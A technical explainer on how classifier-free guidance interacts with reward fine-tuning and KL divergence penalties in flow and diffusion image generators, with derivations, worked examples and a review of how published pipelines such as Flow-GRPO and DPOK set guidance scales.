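# Classifier-free guidance and divergence control in reward-tuned diffusion and flow models

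## Guidance, reward fine-tuning and the penalty for drifting from the base model

Text-to-image generators such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium turn a written prompt into a picture. After the original training, developers often tune such a model so that its pictures score higher on some automatic measure, such as a count of the requested objects or a prediction of how much people would like the result. This is called reward fine-tuning, and the model before this tuning is the base model. Because the tuning can ruin a good model, many training recipes include a divergence penalty, a term in the loss that grows as the tuned model moves away from the base model. Most of these generators also rely on classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that changes the pictures without changing the model's weights. At each sampling step, the software runs the network once with the prompt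 and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two outputs.

Suppose two teams tune the same base model and both report a divergence of 0.05 from it. Team A turned guidance off for the calculation and compared the old and new networks' outputs for the prompt. Team B left guidance on, at the strength it uses for making pictures. The figures measure different things, because only Team B's includes any change in the network's output for an empty prompt. That output goes into every guided picture, so Team A's guided pictures may have moved much further than 0.05 suggests. The teams also measured from different starting points, Team A from the unguided base model and Team B from the base model as people normally use it, and the two produce very different images.

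### How the model makes an image

Flow matching, the method behind most recent image generators, starts from a simple construction. Take a training image $x_0$ and a sample of Gaussian noise $x_1$ of the same size, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the image turns into noise at the constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The network is trained to predict that velocity from the mixture, the time and the prompt, with squared error as the loss. Many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the best possible prediction is the average velocity over all of them. To make a new image, the sampler starts with pure noise at $t = 1$, takes a short step against the predicted velocity, gets a new prediction from the network, and repeats until $t = 0$. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 such steps by default, according to *Flow-GRPO*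 (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which applied online reinforcement learning to flow models. Some papers, including *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (Cai, Su and Wang, 2026), put the noise at $t = 0$ and the image at $t = 1$, which flips the sign of the velocity but does not affect anything below.

Older diffusion models predict the noise in the mixture instead of the velocity, and their samplers usually add a little fresh noise at each step. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), an early reinforcement learning method for image generators, draws each step from a Gaussian with a fixed variance and a mean that depends on the network's prediction. A linear formula converts a noise prediction into a velocity, so guidance uses the same arithmetic for both families.

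### What guidance adds

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance as a way to strengthen a model's response to its prompt. It needs a network that can work with or without one. Training therefore drops the prompt at random from a fraction of the examples, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes, and the network learns a conditional prediction $v_c$ (with the prompt) and an unconditional prediction $v_\varnothing$ (with an empty one). The guided prediction extrapolates from the second through the first:

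$$v_w = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing) = w\,v_c + (1-w)\,v_\varnothing.$$

The factor $w$ is the guidance scale. "No guidance" means $w = 1$, where the sampler uses only the conditional prediction. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives $w = 4.5$ as the standard setting for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At that setting, the guided prediction is 4.5 times the conditional prediction minus 3.5 times the unconditional one. Some papers write the scale as $1 + a$, so their $a$ equals $w - 1$, and $a = 0$ means no guidance.

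The usual account of why this works is that guidance reweights the distribution from which the model samples. At each noise level the target becomes

$$\tilde p_t(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p_t(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p_t(x \mid c)}{p_t(x \mid \varnothing)}\right)^{w-1},$$

where $c$ is the prompt. The ratio is large for pictures that are much likelier with the prompt than without it. With the prompt "a corgi", a portrait of a corgi gains weight, while a wide view of a park with a corgi somewhere in it loses weight. This account is only a rough guide to the finished images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GuidanceNFT*, a method for tuning guided models, point out that a guided sampler's intermediate distributions can differ from the ones that adding noise back to its finished images would give. "The base model at $w = 4.5$" is therefore whatever comes out when someone runs a particular sampler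 at that setting; the formula alone does not fix it.

Guidance greatly improves the base model's scores. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, Liu and colleagues measured the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 0.28 without guidance and 0.64 at $w = 4$. Its accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Cao and colleagues found similar gains at $w = 4.5$, from 0.28 to 0.63 on GenEval and from 0.13 to 0.57 on text rendering. Guidance also raised the base model's score on Human Preference Score v3, a learned model of which images people like, from −0.76 at $w = 1$ to 7.46 at $w = 2$ and 9.96 at $w = 4.5$, after which it barely changed (10.04 at $w = 6$). These scores are automatic, so it is safer to say they measure "apparent quality", but the choice of metric is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

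The main drawback of raising the guidance scale is reduced variety. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (Floros, Koritska and colleagues, 2026) summarises the common understanding that, in text-to-image models, a higher scale improves agreement with the text but makes samples less diverse and, at large values, less natural-looking. Guidance also requires more computation, since every step needs two network evaluations instead of one.

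A few models avoid the second evaluation because they learned guidance during training. Model Guidance, one of the schemes on which Liu and colleagues tested GuidanceNFT, trains the network to output a guided prediction directly. The effective scale is $1/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant fixed in pretraining ($\lambda = 0.75$ would give a scale of 4). Such a model has no setting that recovers the plain conditional prediction, so Team A's measurement method can't be used on it.

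### Tuning towards a reward, and what goes wrong

In reward fine-tuning, the current model generates a group of images for a prompt, a scoring program rates them, and a weight update makes the better images more likely and the worse ones less likely. The process then repeats with images from the updated model. Flow-GRPO scores each image relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

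The score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Some proxies are rules. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues used one minus the relative error in the number of objects. For lettering, they divided the edit distance between the rendered and requested text by the length of the requested text, then subtracted the result from one, with a floor at zero. Other proxies are learned, such as PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. Each of these proxies leaves something out. For example, an image with the right characters on a blank background gets a perfect score under the lettering rule.

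In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while quality or diversity falls in ways the reward does not measure. Liu and colleagues show a model tuned on lettering that renders the requested words but omits the surrounding scene. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval with or without the penalty, but a separate image-quality score on unrelated prompts fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it, and only to 4.01 with it. When PickScore was the reward, the quality scores held up, but outputs converged on a single style and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Fan and colleagues mention over-saturated and non-photorealistic images as common results of an earlier approach, supervised training weighted by reward.

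A high guidance scale also causes two of these symptoms, lost variety and an unnatural look, in models that have not been fine-tuned. It is therefore hard to tell from the images alone whether guidance or reward fine-tuning is responsible.

### The divergence penalty

The standard remedy is to maximise the reward minus a charge for moving away. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, write the objective as

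$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}[\,r(x_0)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the proxy reward, $p_\theta$ is the distribution of finished images from the tuned model, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution of finished images from the reference, the model from which the penalty measures drift. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over images drawn from the tuned model, of the log ratio of their probability under the tuned model to their probability under the reference. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. This is the endpoint KL, because it compares distributions of finished images.

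If the search over distributions were unrestricted, the problem would have an exact solution, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give as

$$p^\star(x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

The best tuned model is the reference model with its distribution reweighted by reward. If one image's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its odds against the other by $e$, about 2.7. The reference's guidance scale therefore determines whether training reweights the guided distribution ($w = 4.5$) or the one that scored 0.28 on GenEval ($w = 1$).

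The objective also penalizes lost variety fairly lightly. If a tuned model produced only images from a subset that makes up one-hundredth of the reference's output, in unchanged proportions, its endpoint KL would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, however large or detailed the images. But the divergence can grow without limit if the tuned model produces images that the reference would almost never make.

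Nobody can compute the endpoint KL of a real generator exactly, because the probability of a finished image is an integral over all the noisy paths that could have led to it, and Fan and colleagues note that this integral has no known closed form. The KL for a single step is easier to compute if the step is random. An ordinary flow sampler is deterministic, so two models with different predictions land on different points, and the KL between the two steps is infinite. Flow-GRPO avoids this by adding noise of strength $\sigma_t$ at each step and adjusting the direction of travel to compensate. In continuous time, the adjusted process has the same distribution at every $t$ as the deterministic one, and in practice each step becomes a Gaussian draw.

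Two Gaussians with the same variance $s^2$ have a KL divergence of half the squared distance between their means, divided by $s^2$. For a step of length $\Delta t$ the variance is $\sigma_t^2 \Delta t$, and the predicted velocity enters the mean with the coefficient $k_t\,\Delta t$, where $k_t = 1 + \sigma_t^2(1-t)/(2t)$. Everything else in the mean cancels when both models start the step from the same point. What remains is the per-step KL, which Liu and colleagues give in an equivalent form in *Flow-GRPO*:

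$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{k_t^2\,\Delta t}{2\,\sigma_t^2}\;\lVert v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

The divergence from the base model is the squared difference between two velocity predictions, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the sampler. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which turns $k_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ into $(a/2 + 1/a)^2\,(1-t)/t$. The same difference in velocity counts 81 times as much at $t = 0.1$, near the finished image, as at $t = 0.9$. For a fixed velocity difference, lowering the noise level $a$ from 0.7 to 0.1 multiplies the divergence by about 32. Divergence figures from different samplers are therefore hard to compare, even without guidance.

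Fan and colleagues prove that the sum of the per-step terms is an upper bound on the endpoint KL when both models start from the same noise distribution. Over a whole path from noise to image, the KL divergence equals the sum of the expected per-step divergences, with the expectation over paths that the tuned model itself takes. Discarding the intermediate states and keeping only the image can lower this divergence but never raise it. A small sum therefore guarantees a small change in the distribution of images. A large sum does not imply a large change, because, as Passaro and colleagues observe, the penalty grows when the sampling dynamics change even if the distribution of finished images stays exactly the same.

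Minimising the sum instead of the endpoint KL can also change the optimum. Uehara and colleagues show that the per-step version leads to the same reweighted distribution $p^\star$ when the optimisation can also change the initial noise, for which their sum includes a term. Fan and colleagues keep the initial noise fixed, so the theorem does not cover their method. Many newer methods approximate the KL more loosely. They add fresh noise to finished images and penalise the squared velocity difference on the noised images, with a time weighting that Passaro and colleagues call heuristic. The KL these methods report is therefore, strictly speaking, a distance between velocity predictions.

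### Three places to measure

All of these penalties compare a velocity $v_\theta$ with a velocity $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a model with guidance has more than one velocity to offer. Write $\delta_c$ for the conditional shift, the change in the conditional prediction between the base model and the tuned model at the same noisy image, and $\delta_\varnothing$ for the unconditional shift. The guided shift follows from the guidance formula:

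$$\delta_w = w\,\delta_c + (1-w)\,\delta_\varnothing.$$

Cao and colleagues distinguish three penalties that one can build from these.

| Where the penalty applies | Quantity | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional prediction | $\lVert\delta_c\rVert^2$ | Any change in the unconditional prediction |
| Both predictions separately | $\lVert\delta_c\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta_\varnothing\rVert^2$ (equal weights shown) | Nothing, at the noisy images it samples |
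| Guided prediction | $\lVert w\,\delta_c + (1-w)\,\delta_\varnothing\rVert^2$ | Joint changes that cancel at the chosen $w$ |

Penalising only the conditional prediction for drifting from the base model takes the least compute, and it is the natural choice when the tuned model will run without guidance. If guidance is turned back on at sampling time, the output also depends on the unconditional prediction, which the penalty did not constrain. The two predictions share weights, so an update aimed at the conditional prediction can easily change the unconditional one.

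Penalising both predictions separately closes that gap but is stricter than necessary, because it penalises shifts even where they would offset each other in the guided prediction. Cao and colleagues prefer to penalise the guided prediction, which is the combination the sampler uses. The two predictions may then move together as long as the combination stays the same. However, shifts that cancel at one scale, such as $w = 4.5$, do not cancel at another, such as $w = 2$, so the penalty no longer controls the guided prediction if a user changes the scale. The scale also multiplies the shifts before they are squared, so the size of the penalty depends on $w$ even when the model weights are identical. The comparison also takes four network predictions at each noisy image, two from the tuned model and two from the frozen one, whereas the conditional penalty needs two.

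## How the guidance scale changes the measured divergence

Take one base model, one tuned model and one noisy image, and compute the per-step KL at $w = 1$ and again at $w = 4.5$. The weights are the same both times, but the second figure can be twenty times the first, equal to it, or zero. Rearranging the guided shift shows why:

$$\delta_w = w\,\delta_c + (1-w)\,\delta_\varnothing = \delta_c + (w-1)(\delta_c - \delta_\varnothing).$$

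Here $\delta_c - \delta_\varnothing$ is the amount by which tuning has changed the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions. With the guided shift in place of the plain velocity difference, the per-step KL from Flow-GRPO becomes

$$D_w = \frac{k_t^2\,\Delta t}{2\,\sigma_t^2}\;\lVert w\,\delta_c + (1-w)\,\delta_\varnothing\rVert^2.$$

The fraction in front depends on the sampler but not on $w$, so we can compare penalties at two guidance scales by comparing the squared lengths. The multiples in the next two subsections are calculated from these formulas, so they are only possible values. Finding the actual multiples requires measurements on a real run.

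### Three cases at a scale of 4.5

Suppose tuning changes the network's output for the prompt but not for an empty prompt. Then $\delta_\varnothing = 0$, the guided shift is $4.5\,\delta_c$, and the penalty is $4.5^2 = 20.25$ times the unguided one. Liu and colleagues set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04 for their GenEval and text-rendering runs. With a guided penalty, that value would penalize the conditional shift as much as $\beta = 0.81$ would with an unguided one. A team that switched from the unguided penalty to the guided one would have to lower $\beta$ from 0.04 to about 0.002 to penalize the shift equally.

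The effect on training can be smaller than that. In some recipes, the reward gradient also passes through the guided prediction. Guidance then multiplies the reward's gradient with respect to the conditional prediction by $w$ and the penalty's by $w^2$, so at $w = 4.5$ the penalty increases relative to the reward by a factor of 4.5. That factor is 20.25 when the reward term acts directly on the conditional prediction, as in the method of Cao and colleagues.

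If tuning moves the conditional and unconditional predictions by the same amount in the same direction, the gap between them does not change. The guided shift then equals the conditional shift at every guidance scale, so the guided and unguided penalties are equal. This would roughly happen if tuning changed all pictures in the same way whatever the prompt, for instance by moving them towards one colour palette.

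The guided penalty can also be zero when both predictions have moved. Setting $\delta_w = 0$ gives

$$\delta_\varnothing = \frac{w}{w-1}\,\delta_c,$$

which at $w = 4.5$ means an unconditional shift of about 1.29 times the conditional one. Cao and colleagues point out this cancellation for their own penalty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation*, derive the same condition for a student model that learns to match a teacher's guided predictions. For the same pair of shifts, an unguided penalty would charge $\lVert\delta_c\rVert^2$ in full, and a penalty on both predictions separately, with equal weights, would charge about 2.65 times that.

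If the guided shift is zero at every noisy image the sampler visits, the guided pictures at that scale have not changed, so their reward cannot have gone up. A successful run is therefore unlikely to end in complete cancellation. The realistic concern is partial cancellation, where the guided penalty measures only part of the shift.

Intermediate cases depend on the relative length of the two shifts and the angle between them. With $\rho$ for the length of the unconditional shift divided by that of the conditional shift, and $\kappa$ for the cosine of the angle,

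$$\frac{\lVert\delta_w\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta_c\rVert^2} = w^2 + (w-1)^2\rho^2 - 2w(w-1)\,\rho\,\kappa.$$

For two shifts of equal length at $w = 4.5$, the ratio is 1 if they point the same way, 4.15 if their cosine is 0.9, and 32.5 if they are at right angles. For a given positive cosine $\kappa$, the lowest ratio over all choices of lengths is $w^2(1-\kappa^2)$. At $w = 4.5$, this minimum is below 1 only if the cosine exceeds 0.975, so the guided penalty can be lower than the unguided one only when the shifts are almost parallel.

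Even if cancellation would otherwise be rare, the gradient of the guided penalty leads towards it. If the two predictions could move independently, a gradient step on $\tfrac12\lVert\delta_w\rVert^2$ would change the conditional shift in proportion to $-4.5\,\delta_w$ and the unconditional shift in proportion to $+3.5\,\delta_w$. Suppose a reward update has moved only the conditional prediction, by $h$. Descending the penalty alone then reduces the conditional shift to $0.38h$ and increases the unconditional shift to $0.48h$, where the penalty is zero and the descent stops. In a real network the two predictions share weights, so the path would differ, but the gradient still pushes the unconditional prediction to follow the conditional one whenever it flows through both.

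### Changing the scale after training

People who use an image generator can usually set the guidance scale themselves. If training penalised the guided shift at $w$ and a user samples at $w'$, the shift changes by

$$\delta_{w'} - \delta_w = (w' - w)(\delta_c - \delta_\varnothing).$$

The training penalty limited $\delta_w$ but did not separately limit $\delta_c - \delta_\varnothing$, so a small penalty in training does not guarantee a small penalty at another guidance scale. The possible error grows in proportion to the change in scale.

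With zero penalty at $w = 4.5$, if the conditional shift is $h$, the unconditional shift is $1.29h$, and the conditional shift minus the unconditional shift is $-0.29h$. Turning guidance off lowers the scale by 3.5, to $w = 1$, and changes the guided shift from zero to $h$. Raising the scale to 7 changes it to $-0.71h$. Very roughly, if tuning made the pictures warmer at $w = 1$, it would make them cooler at $w = 7$ and have no effect at $w = 4.5$. The table gives the squared guided shift as a multiple of the squared conditional shift.

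| How the predictions moved | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | $w=4.5$ | $w=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional only | 1 | 4 | 20.25 | 49 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconditional 1.29 times as far, same direction | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Equal lengths, at right angles | 1 | 5 | 32.5 | 85 |

The $w = 1$ column is the same in every row, so an unguided penalty has the same value in all of these cases. If a model is trained with that penalty and then sampled at $w = 7$, the squared shift could be half as large as the one measured at $w = 1$, or 85 times as large.

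The table also assumes a fixed noisy image. In practice, a sampler at a different scale follows a different path, so it may reach noisy images where the training penalty was never applied. This could happen even if the penalty kept both shifts near zero during training.

### Finding out which case a run is in

For a given set of noisy images, the lengths of the conditional and unconditional shifts and the cosine between them determine how the measured divergence changes with the guidance scale. All three can be computed from the four network predictions that the guided penalty already needs. If only the penalty can be logged, evaluating it at three scales gives the same information, because the squared guided shift is quadratic in $w$. For example, its values at 1, 2 and 4.5 on the same noisy images determine its value at every other scale.

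Logging these numbers separately by noise level would be sensible. Cai and colleagues prove, for an ideal model and under assumptions about how the training images cluster, that the conditional and unconditional predictions converge very quickly as a sample nears its target cluster. If the base and tuned models both behave this way, the two shifts nearly coincide during the last steps, and guidance makes little difference to the penalty there. Flow-GRPO's KL gives those steps the most weight, so an average over the whole path could make the shifts look equal even if they differed widely at high noise.

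The closest published log appears to be Li and colleagues', though it covers distillation, where a student model learns to copy a teacher, rather than reward tuning. They recorded the lengths of the student's conditional and unconditional errors separately at every optimiser step. The algebra is the same as above, with the teacher in place of the frozen base model.

In one experiment, the teacher was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with added weights that specialised it in rendering text. The student started as the base model without those weights and trained at $w = 4.5$. Both models used the same empty prompt for the unconditional prediction. The student's errors on the conditional and unconditional predictions fell together, even when the loss covered only the conditional prediction.

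The experiment also implies that specialising the teacher moved both its conditional and unconditional predictions, although Li and colleagues do not draw this inference. Because the student started as the base model, its initial errors were the teacher's own shifts from the base model, up to the sampler's coefficient. Both errors later fell, so both started above zero. A calculation that assumes only the conditional prediction moves would therefore not describe this teacher. The log contains lengths but no angles, which is not enough to distinguish nearly equal shifts from shifts in different directions.

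In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the teacher a reference picture that the student did not receive, and this picture affected both the teacher's conditional and unconditional predictions. They trained the student at $w = 2$ to match the guided prediction. The student's conditional error fell while its unconditional error rose, and its pictures drifted away from the reference style, most visibly at $w = 1$.

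Their video experiment measured the damage with Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real clips (lower is better). The teacher received a body pose for every frame, while the student received poses for only four frames. Training used $w = 5$.

| Training loss | $w=5$ | $w=3$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the guided prediction | 67 | 134 | 508 |
| Match both predictions separately | 54 | 57 | 71 |
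| Match the conditional prediction and the gap | 59 | 56 | 61 |

The loss in the bottom row is $\lVert e_c\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert e_c - e_\varnothing\rVert^2$, where $e_c$ and $e_\varnothing$ are the conditional and unconditional errors. The same formula would work as a divergence penalty if shifts replaced the errors. It would limit the guided shift at every scale, because every guided shift is a combination of the conditional shift and its difference from the unconditional shift. Li and colleagues tested the loss only for distillation.

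It is uncertain how much of this carries over to reward tuning. A tuned model and its frozen reference normally receive the same prompt and the same empty prompt, as in the text-rendering experiment, where nothing went wrong. But distillation pulls the errors in both the conditional and unconditional predictions towards zero, whereas a reward keeps pushing the tuned model away from the base model, and a guided penalty resists only one combination of the shifts in these predictions. The video result shows how large the failure can be when the two predictions shift differently, though the text-rendering result suggests that they often don't.

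Comparisons of finished images can supplement these logs, but the relevant comparison is between two models at the same guidance scale. In work by Li and colleagues, a text-rendering student scored 94.1% at $w = 4.5$ and 73.9% at $w = 1$. The student inherited nearly all of this drop from its teacher, whose score fell from 94.1% to 75.2%, so they caution against reading it as a failure to generalise across scales.

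Passaro and colleagues describe a drift measure that suits this purpose. For each prompt, they compute a Fréchet distance between image features of the tuned model's samples and those of the reference model's samples, then average over prompts. Using the reference's samples instead of real photographs keeps the base model's existing flaws out of the measurement. The absolute values mean little by themselves, but one could repeat the measurement at several guidance scales, using the same scale for both models each time. If drift were small at the training scale and much larger above and below it, that would suggest cancellation.

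### Why adding noise to a guided sampler changes its output

Guidance also complicates the per-step KL through the noisy sampler itself. When Flow-GRPO adds noise, it corrects the direction of travel using the score, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, which points towards the region where noisy images are denser. The noise spreads the samples out, and the correction draws them back in. These effects cancel if the score is that of the samples' current distribution.

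The network outputs a velocity, so the software has to work out the score from it. For a true denoising velocity this is easy. The velocity is the average of $x_1 - x_0$ over all the image-noise pairs that could have produced the mixture $x$, and $x$ itself equals $(1-t)$ times the average image plus $t$ times the average noise. Adding $(1-t)v$ to $x$ therefore cancels the image part and leaves the average noise. The score is minus the average noise divided by $t$, so

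$$\nabla\log p_t(x) = -\frac{x + (1-t)\,v(x)}{t}.$$

Liu and colleagues derive this identity for a flow model trained on data. It relies on $v$ being an average over real pairs, but a guided velocity extrapolates beyond such averages. Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, give an example with clusters of data arranged evenly around the origin. At pure noise, a denoising velocity points to the average finished image, which for the conditional model is the centre of the requested cluster. The guided velocity points to a target $w$ times as far from the origin, so when $w = 3$, a cluster at distance 1 produces a target at distance 3.

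The identity that converts velocity to a score also works for the guided velocity. *PathGuide* (2026), a method for adjusting guidance during sampling, notes that this conversion is affine (linear plus a constant). Since the weights $w$ and $1-w$ add up to one, the result is $w$ times the conditional score plus $1-w$ times the unconditional score. This is the score of the reweighted density $\tilde p_t$, but guided samples do not generally follow that density. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) attribute the mismatch to the order of operations, since reweighting two noisy distributions differs from reweighting the clean distributions and then adding noise. Peng and Ma therefore treat $\tilde p_t$ as a description of the guided velocity at one instant.

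*VGGRPO* (2026), a method for tuning video generators, restates the usual justification for the noisy sampler, which rests on two claims. The first is that any deterministic flow has a family of noisy counterparts with the same distribution at every time. This remains true under guidance, given the right score. The second is that a formula in $v$ and $x$ gives that score, which is no longer true under guidance. An ideal model avoids this problem at $w = 1$ because the sampler then follows the true conditional path, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains. Real networks only approximate the ideal model. Ho and Salimans cautioned in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) that a network's score estimates need not be the gradient of any function.

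Bradley and Nakkiran prove that the mismatch reaches the finished samples. They use a one-dimensional example in which the conditional distribution has variance 1 and the unconditional one has variance 2, both centred on zero. With exact scores, deterministic guided sampling gives a variance of $2^{1-w}$, and their noisy sampler gives $(2 - 2^{2-2w})/(2w-1)$. The same example can be solved for Flow-GRPO's noise schedule in continuous time. With $\eta = a^2/2$, where $a$ is the noise level, the variance is

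$$\eta\,2^{(1-w)(1+\eta)}\int_0^\infty \frac{(2+\lambda)^{(w-1)(1+\eta)}}{(1+\lambda)^{w(1+\eta)}}\,d\lambda.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ recovers Bradley and Nakkiran's formula, and letting $\eta$ go to zero recovers the deterministic one. The figures for $w = 4.5$ below are calculated from these expressions.

| Distribution | Variance at $w=1$ | Variance at $w=4.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic guided sampler | 1 | 0.088 |
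| Noisy sampler, Flow-GRPO schedule with $a = 0.7$ | 1 | 0.157 |
| Noisy sampler of Bradley and Nakkiran | 1 | 0.249 |
| Reweighted density $\tilde p_0$ | 1 | 0.364 |

Without guidance, all four samplers give the same variance. At $w = 4.5$, the Flow-GRPO schedule gives nearly 1.8 times the variance of the deterministic sampler for the same model. A penalty computed on noisy steps therefore uses the noisy sampler's distribution as its reference, even if users only see samples from the deterministic one.

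The KL formula still holds under guidance, because it requires only two Gaussian steps with the same variance, whether or not the velocity is a true denoising velocity. The bound on the endpoint KL also holds, as long as both models use the same noisy sampler, guidance scale and initial noise. However, the bound no longer applies to images from the deterministic sampler, because guidance removes the guarantee that the noisy and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution.

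Reward tuning can weaken that link even at $w = 1$. The identity holds for the base model because flow-matching training pushes its output towards the average velocity. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of well-scored sampling paths but has no term that preserves this property. The tuned model's noisy and deterministic samplers may therefore produce different distributions even without guidance, though a strong penalty would limit the difference.

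It isn't clear how much the mismatch matters for real images. Liu and colleagues compared 40-step deterministic and noisy samples from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found them visually indistinguishable, which suggests that the noise does no obvious harm to individual images. But a comparison by eye would probably miss a change in variety across many samples, which the Gaussian example predicts. A better test would draw a few hundred images per prompt from the untuned model with each sampler, at the same guidance scale, and compare the spread of the two sets.

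## What published training pipelines measure

Reward tuning requires a guidance scale at four points: sampling the training images, calculating how likely the updated model would be to repeat the same sampling steps, computing the divergence penalty, and evaluating the finished model. The divergence penalty needs two scales, one for the tuned model and one for the reference. These scales can all differ, and published descriptions often give none of them.

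### How guidance enters the likelihood ratio

In Flow-GRPO and similar methods, the sampler records each noisy step. The trainer then computes a likelihood ratio for each step, which is the step's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Training pushes the ratio up for steps that led to images that scored well and down for the others.

Let $\xi$ be the random noise in the recorded step, in units of the step's standard deviation. Let $u$ be the change in the step's mean since sampling, in the same units. For two Gaussians with equal variance,

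$$\log(\text{ratio}) = u\cdot\xi - \tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

Before any update, $u$ is zero and the ratio is one. The second term is never positive, so the ratio falls below one more often than above it. *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for this kind of training, mentions this negative bias as the problem that a variant called GRPO-Guard corrects. If an update changes only the conditional prediction, guidance multiplies $u$ by $w$. At $w = 4.5$, the first term becomes 4.5 times as large and the second 20.25 times, which implies that guidance makes the bias worse.

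Trainers also clip the ratio, so a step stops contributing to the update once its ratio has moved far enough in the direction that the reward favours. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, 2026) gives a clip range of 0.0001 for baselines that follow Flow-GRPO's settings. With guidance at 4.5, the change in the conditional prediction needed to reach that limit is about 4.5 times smaller than without guidance. Two runs with the same clip range but different guidance scales therefore learn at different rates, even if neither has a divergence penalty.

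A program could also sample at one guidance scale and compute the ratio at another. Liu and colleagues' code repository includes a test that catches some of these errors. The user makes the sampling model and the trained model identical, then checks that the ratio is exactly one. If the sampler stored a probability at $w = 4.5$ and the trainer recomputed it at $w = 1$, the ratio would differ from one.

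The test can miss a mismatch if the trainer recomputes both probabilities. Both would then use $w = 1$ and the ratio would be one, even though the recorded steps came from a guided sampler. The update would treat guidance's contribution to each step as random noise. This matters for verl-omni, a training framework that runs sampling and training in separate software. One variant in its *FlowGRPO Trainer* skips recomputing the old probabilities, which implies that the standard version recomputes them.

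Rounding errors make the test harder to interpret under guidance. Liu and colleagues warn that low-precision arithmetic, and even a change of batch size, can slightly alter the probabilities. If the conditional and unconditional predictions have independent rounding errors of equal size, the guided prediction at $w = 4.5$ has an error 5.7 times as large ($\sqrt{4.5^2 + 3.5^2}$).

### DDPO and DPOK

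DDPO, published in 2023 by Kevin Black, Michael Janner and colleagues, was among the first widely used reinforcement learning methods for text-to-image diffusion models. It treats each denoising step as a decision and scores the whole sequence by the finished image. Its PyTorch version has a guidance scale for sampling, commonly 5.0, and a separate switch that applies guidance at the same scale when the trainer recomputes the likelihoods. DDPO has no divergence penalty, so it doesn't need a reference model.

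Fan and colleagues developed DPOK independently at about the same time, and it does include a penalty, the KL divergence between the transitions $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, z)$ and the same transitions under the pretrained model, where $z$ is the prompt. The paper leaves unclear whether these transitions include guidance. The guided prediction has its own symbol, $\bar\epsilon_\theta$, which does not appear in the penalty or in the formula for a step's mean, and this suggests an unguided penalty. However, the paper introduces guidance as the way the model samples from $p_\theta(x_0 \mid z)$, the distribution whose drift Fan and colleagues want to limit. Their bound on the endpoint KL holds under either reading, and the derivation gives no value for $w$.

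The sampling scale affects DPOK's penalty even under the unguided reading, because the penalty averages over the noisy images that the current model visits, and guidance changes which ones those are. To save computation, Fan and colleagues drop the gradient term for how a weight update changes which noisy images the sampler visits. Without that term, the penalty pulls the two models' predictions together on the images the sampler visits, but does not steer the sampler away from noisy images where the predictions differ.

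### Flow-GRPO

The first published version of Flow-GRPO gives a penalty formula and coefficients, but no guidance scale for sampling, the likelihood ratio, the penalty or evaluation. According to verl-omni's guide to Flow-GRPO, training raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% and text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. When Cao and colleagues tested the base model, its scores were similar to these starting figures at $w = 4.5$ and less than half as high without guidance. Flow-GRPO's baseline evaluation therefore almost certainly used guidance, at a scale close to 4.5.

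The training scale is less certain but was probably the same. Liu and colleagues built their code on the PyTorch version of DDPO, which can also apply the sampling scale to the likelihoods. They added training without guidance for Stable Diffusion 3 in October 2025, which suggests the earlier scripts for that model used guidance.

Neither the paper nor the repository's instructions give the guidance scale for the frozen reference. Flow-GRPO uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Switching off the added weights recovers the base model, so the simplest program would run the same code with them on and then off, using the same guidance scale both times. The results also suggest that the two scales match. The penalised GenEval run kept image quality close to that of the guided base model, which would be surprising if the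 penalty had been pulling its guided images towards unguided ones.

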